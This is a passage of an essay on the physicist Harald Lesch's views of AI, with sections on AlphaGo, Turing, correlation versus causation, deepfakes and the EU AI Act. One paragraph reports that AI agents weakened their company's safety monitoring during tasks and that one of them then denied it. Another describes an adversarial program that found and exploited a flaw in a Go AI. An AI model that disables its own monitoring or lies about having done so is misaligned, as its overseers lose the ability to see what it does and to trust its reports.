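Silver's remark that the system could move from Go to any other domain alarmed Lesch and Kamphausen most. In English, Silver said this would be possible *if* a program could learn from a blank slate. The formula shows a second condition, that something must supply z. In Go, the rules do this by determining the winner. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, soon mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi, whose rules also determine the winner. The method has since spread to mathematics and programming, because a computer can check a proof or test a piece of code.

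The authors move directly from Go to office work, predicting that computers will do all the work in many administrations and service companies. They concede that the machines may do it better, and ask what will become of the people. Unlike Go, most office work has no agreed score. The language models that now draft letters and answer customers first learned from huge amounts of human writing, which is almost the opposite of AlphaGo Zero's method. Developers added training by trial and error afterwards.

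Administrative offices have not emptied so far. Germany's public service grew from about 4.8 million employees in 2018 to about 5.4 million in 2024. But in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other occupations. This finding fits the worry about desk jobs in the 2018 book better than the German total does, though that total can hide losses in particular offices.

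### Turing and the loss of control

The authors write that things are happening in computing that we no longer understand and may at some point be unable to control. They support this with a saying they attribute to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, that only machines can understand machines. They add that the machines may not want to talk to us at all.

The saying does not appear in Turing's well-known papers on machine intelligence. It may come from the 2014 film *The Imitation Game*, where Turing's character wonders whether only a machine can defeat another machine, the German cipher machine Enigma. The real Turing did tell *The Times* in 1949 that another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine, which sounds like a joke. His 1936 theorem poses a problem for the saying because it implies that no machine can work out for every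 program whether it will ever stop.

Other statements by Turing would have supported Lesch's argument better. In 1950 he expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. In a talk a year later, he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

The saying still has some truth, as an example from Go shows. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in another, KataGo, which had learned mainly by playing itself. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of the games, although it was a poor Go player by human standards. People could understand the flaw once the program had found it, and one of the researchers, the amateur player Kellin Pelrine, learned to exploit it and beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

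AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, are a better test of control than a program that only picks Go moves. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during their tasks, and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

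The disclosure supports the book's cautious sentence about control. It gives much less support to the book's picture of machines that refuse to talk to us, because an agent can disable a monitor just because it blocks a task, without any wish to rule. The public learned the details from the company's own blog post, so societal control of such systems would require a way to learn about these incidents that does not depend on the company.

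### Intelligence and espionage

Lesch and Kamphausen point out that "intelligence" in English also means espionage, as in Central Intelligence Agency. They write that this should make the link between AI and the aims of Google, Amazon and Facebook clear to everyone.

The term "artificial intelligence" is older than Amazon (founded in 1994), Google (1998) and Facebook (2004), so it reveals nothing about them. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop to mean learning, reasoning and the use of language.

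The book could have cited the companies' accounts as good evidence. In 2017 advertising brought in about 98 per cent of revenue at Facebook and 86 per cent at Google's parent company, and both firms used data about people to decide who saw which advertisement. Amazon earned most of its revenue from selling goods, so its reasons for collecting data were partly different. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency confirmed the tie to espionage in June 2013. They showed that the agency was obtaining users' data from Google and Facebook under a programme called PRISM.

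DeepMind was involved in a case of this kind. In July 2017, three months before the AlphaGo Zero paper, Britain's data protection authority ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients without properly telling them. The company used the records to test an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury. The app had a medical purpose and did not use AI. The failure to inform patients is a more precise complaint than the one about espionage, and a regulator could act on it.

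### Feasibility and solutionism

The preface also blames a scientific *Machbarkeitswahn*, a mania for feasibility. The authors do not define the word. In ordinary German, it is a reproach to people who think that everything is possible and that whatever is possible should happen.

The Belarusian-born writer Evgeny Morozov made a related criticism of Silicon Valley in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He attacked "solutionism", the habit of treating social and political problems as if a technical product could solve them. One of his examples is BinCam, an experimental kitchen bin with a phone in its lid. The phone photographed the rubbish, strangers online judged how well the household recycled, and the results went on Facebook. Morozov worried that people would recycle for points, and that nobody would ask why there was so much packaging.

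Critics of *Machbarkeitswahn* object to building something just because we can, while Morozov questions whether a product could solve the problem. Human cloning would trouble those critics more than it would Morozov, who would be more troubled by BinCam. Lesch's remark in the 2017 essay that people should consider a technology's consequences before introducing it fits the objection to *Machbarkeitswahn*.

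Despite these two objections, Lesch does not oppose big science. In the same preface he congratulates the physicists who detected gravitational waves with laser instruments several kilometres long, and he wants scientists to propose solutions for climate and energy. He is bothered by how people use their abilities. He compares the detection with a study that found 76 per cent less flying insect mass in German nature reserves than in 1989. Volunteers from an insect society in Krefeld had collected the insects in simple traps, so important knowledge does not always need big machines.

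One chapter of the book is titled "Electricity from the desert", and the history of that idea shows why Morozov's question matters. In 2009 German companies including Siemens and Deutsche Bank joined Desertec, a plan to supply about 15 per cent of Europe's electricity by 2050, largely from North African deserts, for some 400 billion euros. Solar power stations do work in the desert, and Morocco has built large ones. But governments had to agree on power lines and on who would pay, while solar panels at home became cheap, and most of the companies had left by the end of 2014.

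The jigsaw comparison is itself a little solutionist. A jigsaw has one correct picture, and its pieces don't change shape as they are put together, so in the terms of Lesch's 2017 essay it is complicated rather than complex. Society is complex because people change their behaviour when the rules change, and because they disagree about what society should look like.

### Defaults for people who mean well

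The most practical proposals in the opening chapters are based on a line by the playwright Ödön von Horváth: "I'm actually quite different, but I so rarely get round to it." Lesch and Kamphausen think most people want to act ecologically but lack the time, so they want politicians to change what happens when people do nothing.

In their example, a flight from Munich to New York causes 3.865 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, which cost 89 euros to offset through the charity atmosfair. Airlines would include this charge in every ticket, and passengers who did not want to pay would have to tick a box. New tenants would get renewable electricity unless they chose otherwise. Food transported by air would carry a large aeroplane sticker, so that anyone buying strawberries in December would see that they had been flown in.

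Defaults of this kind can work very well. Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz (2015) tested one on almost 42,000 German households looking for an electricity contract online. Among customers who signed a contract, about 7 per cent took green power when they had to select it, compared with 69 per cent when it was already selected.

Lesch and Kamphausen also expect the box to affect the conscience of anyone who ticks it, but this is less certain. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described how day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. About twice as many parents then came late, apparently because they now felt they were paying for a service. A passenger who has paid 89 euros may likewise feel entitled to fly more often.

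The idea transfers easily to digital firms, though that chapter applies it only to ecology. Advertising companies long relied on people not changing their settings. In 2021 Apple began to require apps on its phones to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Most users refused, and Facebook's parent company expected to lose about 10 billion dollars in revenue in 2022. Changing one default affected its business more than years of appeals to users had. But the decision was made by Apple, which also sells advertising. Under Lesch's principle, a parliament should choose such a default after a public debate.

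### Who would decide

The book's 24th chapter shares its title, "The Generations Manifesto", with a citizens' appeal to politicians. *Das Generationen-Manifest* (2013), the version of 6 June 2013, contains ten warnings and ten demands addressed to all German parties before that September's federal election.

Third, the signatories demand that citizens take a more active part in decisions in politics, business and society. They want politicians to leave their ivory towers, have a serious discussion with citizens, and decide on that basis. Elected politicians would therefore still make the final decision. The signatories do not specify how the discussion should take place.

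Their economic demands are firmer. They want strict regulation of private finance, and they want those who made high profits from incalculable risks to pay for the resulting crises. They also want a law obliging multinational companies to protect workers' rights in their own factories and their suppliers'. Some of these demands later became law: a national minimum wage in 2015, a climate protection act in 2019 and a supply chain act in 2021. The manifesto was at most one influence among many, but these laws are evidence against the view that shareholders can veto everything.

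The 2013 text contains no demands about digital companies, perhaps partly because it is dated the same day as the first newspaper reports about PRISM. The principle that whoever causes damage should pay for it could also apply to software firms whose products leak data, not only to banks. The demand for transparency about customers' money could likewise extend to their data.

Lesch stayed involved in the campaign, writing the foreword to *10 Bedingungen für die Rettung unserer Zukunft* ("10 conditions for saving our future"), in which the youth council of the Generations Foundation (Heinisch, Hadj Ammar and colleagues) set out its own conditions.

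By then, others in Germany were working on the digital part. In November 2018, ten organizations concerned with digital, environmental and development policy held the "Bits & Bäume" ("bits and trees") conference in Berlin, with almost 2,000 participants. In the Humanistische Union's *Die Bewegung für Digitalisierung und Nachhaltigkeit* (2019), the organizations call for a digitalization that serves the common good and peace, takes data protection seriously and promotes social and ecological goals together. Their demands are close to Lesch's, and the groups include people who build and study networks.

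Denmark had already tried one way to hold the discussion the manifesto asks for. From 1987 its Board of Technology brought together panels of about fifteen ordinary citizens, who read up on a technology such as genetic engineering, questioned experts in public and wrote recommendations for parliament. The panels could only advise, and parliament ended the board's public status in 2011. But they gave people without technical training the time and information to form a judgement, which Lesch says the speed of technology takes away.

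## Lesch on algorithms and AI since 2019, and the rules made since

In 2020 Lesch published *Unberechenbar* with Thomas Schwartz, a priest and business ethicist. The title can mean "incalculable" or "unpredictable". By 2021 Lesch had also given a lecture on people and machines at the Münchner Volkshochschule, Munich's adult education centre. Ingo Schenk recommended the lecture on a website about digital trends run by the insurer ERGO. He summarized it as questions, including how our perception changes when we rely on algorithms that recognize correlations but not causes, and whether people can grasp the consequences of digitalization at all. In 2017 Lesch had complained that chips were too fast to picture, but his later complaint is about what a program learns and doesn't depend on speed.

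### Correlations and causes

Two things correlate if they tend to occur together. One causes the other if changing the first also changes the second. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 pneumonia patients without asthma on an ordinary ward, and 110 of them died. It sent all 100 patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where 5 died. (These numbers are invented.) The records then give two probabilities:

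P(death | no asthma) = 110/1,000 = 0.11

P(death | asthma) = 5/100 = 0.05

A neural network trained on these records will treat asthma as a good sign. If the hospital believes it and keeps asthma patients on the ordinary ward, perhaps 20 in 100 will die. Statisticians write "do" for something that people bring about instead of merely observing:

P(death | asthma, do(ward)) = 0.20

The records don't contain this last number, because no patient with asthma stayed on the ward. The network's forecast was correct only as long as no one acted on it.

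*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a very similar case from an American project in the 1990s. A program derived rules from hospital records, including one that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Neural networks made the project's most accurate forecasts, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. The researchers could see the asthma rule and remove it, but they had no way to find similar mistakes inside a network.

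Correlations are enough for some purposes, such as setting insurance prices, where the insurer needs to know who is likely to claim but not why. Judging a person by correlations is harder to justify. Austria's employment service developed a program to estimate jobseekers' chances and planned to spend less on those with the worst prospects. The program deducted points for being a woman, and more for women with children or relatives to care for. Those deductions correctly described who had found work in the past, but this was partly due to employers' behavior, which a jobseeker cannot change. The country's data protection authority blocked the program in August 2020, and years of litigation followed.

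Lesch's distinction applies to systems that learn from records, but not to every kind of AI. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program in his 2018 book, learned from the results of its own moves, the way experimenters learn about causes. Language models also pick up causal knowledge that people have written down. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two things causes the other in 97 per cent of a standard set of pairs, such as altitude and temperature, though some of the answers may have been in its training data. But a language model's ability to explain the asthma mistake does not correct a different model that has learned the mistake from the hospital's data.

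### Saving time

Lesch, Geißler and Geißler (2021), in *Alles eine Frage der Zeit* ("It's all a question of time"), give a new explanation for the acceleration that troubled Lesch in 2016. They blame the mechanical clock, because it taught people to treat every hour as the same, whatever the season or the state of their bodies, and so made it possible to convert time into money. People then try to do more and more in each hour and use more resources in the process. Lesch and his co-authors want to give nature and human bodies their own rhythms back.

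The same explanation implies that people will fill the time that a tool such as AI saves them. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, reports a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI. Those who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their working time, and most spent it on other tasks. Their recorded hours did not fall. AI agents can now take over much longer tasks than those chatbots could, but whether people work shorter hours still depends on employers and contracts.

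The book is less reliable on electricity. Lesch and colleagues expect networked household devices to use an extra 70 terawatt-hours a year in the EU. They write that this is more than Germany generates from wind and sun, but German wind and solar plants produced more than 160 terawatt-hours in 2021. They also single out video streaming, and calculate that sending an hour of high-definition film takes 18 watt-hours, as much as a 30-watt lamp uses in 36 minutes. They estimate that a German uses more than 100 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, over five thousand times as much.

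### A machine without an inner perspective

On 25 July 2024 Lesch discussed AI with the philosopher Wilhelm Vossenkuhl at the Catholic Academy in Munich. They began with Hannah Arendt's *Vita activa*, using it to distinguish knowing, which scientists do in research, from thinking, by which people judge their findings and weigh the consequences. In 1958, soon after the launch of the first satellite, Arendt feared that knowing and thinking might separate for good and leave us at the mercy of any technically possible gadget. She called the use of new knowledge a political question of the first order, which society could hardly leave to professional scientists or politicians, and Lesch has made the same demand since 2016.

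Lesch and Vossenkuhl acknowledged that AI helps with weather forecasts and medical diagnosis. They spent more of the evening on its risks, including algorithms that even researchers often cannot understand, and asked whether the technology might take away people's ability to decide for themselves. The academy's magazine, zur debatte (2024), does not separate Lesch's opinions from Vossenkuhl's. Someone in the audience asked who is responsible when people use an AI's answers, a question a parliament would have to settle.

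Lesch gave his own view in May 2025, when ZDF's Marion Leibrecht asked him whether AI could help with existential questions. He said no, describing AI as an algorithm that decides purely by statistics, even when left to itself. In his view, it lacks the inner perspective that such questions depend on, by which he means experiences, hopes, visions and dreams. He added a joke in which someone asks an AI whether God exists, and it replies, "Now, yes." The joke goes back to Fredric Brown's 1954 short story "Answer".

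His answer combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. How a system reaches a result does not determine whether the result is right, since a proof is valid whoever or whatever found it. The lack of an inner life matters more for questions such as how to face death, because a machine with nothing to lose cannot speak from experience. It may still help, since a book has no inner life either and people have found comfort in Seneca's writing for two thousand years. Lesch could reply that Seneca himself had an inner life. The same is true of the millions of people whose writing trained the language models, although a reader of Seneca, unlike a user of these models, knows whose advice he is taking.

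In the same interview, Lesch was amazed by a plant that changes the shape of its leaves to suit its neighbours, and he wondered who in the plant decides. Clever behaviour makes him curious about whether a plant has an inner life, but not about whether a machine does. He gave no argument for treating the two differently.

Whether an algorithm has hopes, dreams or an inner life matters little for controlling it. A lender can use an algorithm that has none of these to refuse someone a loan, and a regulator can restrict such algorithms without first settling the question.

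### Lesch and his guests on television

AI is the first subject listed for Lesch's current television series, ZDF's *Terra X Harald Lesch*. His guests supply much of the expertise. In 2023 Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at Freiburg, explained to him how language models differ from search engines. The Technical University of Munich's *New interview about the impact of AI on our lives* said that Lesch would explain, in an edition of *Leschs Kosmos* about AI, why people must respond now to keep control. The wording is the university's, but it agrees with what Lesch has written since 2016.

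In the summer of 2026 Lesch discussed deepfakes, which are AI-made pictures, sound or video that pass for genuine. The advance notice, *Terra X Harald Lesch im ZDF über KI-Clips und Deepfakes* (2026), warned that real and unreal were becoming harder to tell apart. Lesch questioned his guest Katja Muñoz, who described four errors in thinking that make people easy to manipulate and called them the four horsemen of the apocalypse, according to Oferath (2026), in *Harald Lesch fragt nach KI-Gefahren*.

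Viewers who know their own weaknesses will still miss most good fakes. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers and found that people judged correctly about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Training everyone to be suspicious also makes it easier for a politician caught on a real recording to dismiss it as a fake. Rules for the people who make and spread fakes put less of the burden on viewers.

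Broadcasters have the same problem in their own films. In *Wenn die Wahrheit egal ist* ("When truth doesn't matter"), the philosopher Matthias Warkus (2026) criticizes the growing use of AI images in history documentaries, including those shown under the *Terra X* name. One example shows men in three-cornered hats plotting against the British by candlelight in a Boston tavern in 1773. Warkus thinks such scenes reflect popular culture more than the events. Viewers may well come away believing that the tavern looked like that, even though nobody will take the image for a photograph. He criticizes filmmakers' methods and does not challenge Lesch's argument. If anyone has published a direct rebuttal of Lesch's claims about AI, it has attracted little notice.

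### What the AI Act covers

The European Union has passed a law that does part of what Lesch wants, though he is not known to have called for a particular AI law, a pause in development or a ban. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it came into force that August. The act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few of them. It allows high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, under strict conditions. It requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and adds hardly any requirements for most other AI software, such as spam filters. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

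Its duties begin in stages. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those for high-risk systems, which gives this timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
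| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The bans address the darkest part of the 2017 essay. Nobody in the EU, public or private, may score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated matter, or out of proportion to what they did. The police may not use a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. A company that breaks a ban faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

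For high-risk systems, the Act follows Lesch's order of weighing a technology before introducing it. Before selling a system, a developer must assess the risks, check the training data for bias and document how the system works. In most of the listed fields, however, developers carry out this check themselves. The Act requires a system to be accurate but does not require it to rely on causes. The network that treated asthma as a good sign would have looked accurate on the hospital's own records.

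People must also be able to oversee a high-risk system, understand its limits and stop it. Lesch had predicted that workers would end up watching a few indicators, and the law treats that supervisory job as a safeguard. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require. They accept the system's mistakes or overrule its correct decisions.

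The AI Act's timetable supports Lesch's comparison of ethics to a rail trolley. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for such models halfway through the legislative process. The high-risk duties will not apply to a bank's credit software until more than six and a half years after the proposal.

The Act's rules apply whether a company belongs to its founders, to shareholders or to a city, and they give citizens no vote on what the company builds next. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes or national security, so it would not have covered the espionage that Lesch and Kamphausen complained about. Makers of general-purpose models must document electricity consumption, but the Act sets no limit on it. Market power falls under a different law, the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which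 restricts what the largest platforms may do with their position. In April 2025 the Commission used that law to fine Facebook's parent company 200 million euros for making users choose between paying and letting the company combine their data, but the fine did not make the company smaller.

### Two German alternatives

Nine scholars writing for acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, are wary of images like Lesch's speeding train. In *Mensch und Gesellschaft in der digitalen Transformation* (2026), Neuberger, Bimmer and colleagues argue that digitalization never happens by itself, but is made by companies, agencies, hackers and users, each for their own ends. They say that politicians who tell society to "get fit" for digitalization accept it as fate and stop questioning the firms behind it. The scholars also warn against grand talk of shaping "the" digital transformation without saying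 who should shape it and with what aim, an objection that could also be raised against Lesch's "we".

Neuberger and colleagues agree with Lesch that power is a problem. A few firms, mostly American and Chinese, hold so much of it that creating real alternatives would take an immense effort, and they ask what then becomes of the primacy of democracy. They differ from Lesch in tone and on the purpose of technology. They want neither naive euphoria nor fear to guide decisions, and they warn that reservations should not hold back innovation, since patients stand to gain from better diagnosis. Lesch says technology always aims at something, but they hold that it does not determine its own use. They want researchers to monitor the effects of digital technology as people use it, especially the unintended ones. Such monitoring would suit a system that changes with its users, like Lesch's imaginary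 Florence.

Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at Bonn, disagrees with Lesch more deeply. In *Der Sinn des Denkens* (2018) he denied that computers think at all, which is close to what Lesch told ZDF. By June 2026 he wanted to leave moral questions to AI, according to the headline of *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“* ("Kant was an imbecile"), Bos's report on a three-hour debate in Cologne. He took a milder position that December in *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*, telling Joachim Frank that AI can improve our moral judgement but should have limits.

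If Gabriel is right, machines could close the gap that Lesch described in 2016 by helping ethics to keep up. There is some evidence that people value such help. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o slightly higher than advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. High ratings show that advice is persuasive, not that it is right. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that an early ChatGPT gave contradictory answers on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Participants moved towards whichever answer they had read and underestimated its influence on them. Later models may be more consistent, but a consistent adviser used by hundreds of millions of people would influence their morals more than a contradictory one, and the company that trains it would decide which moral views it favours.
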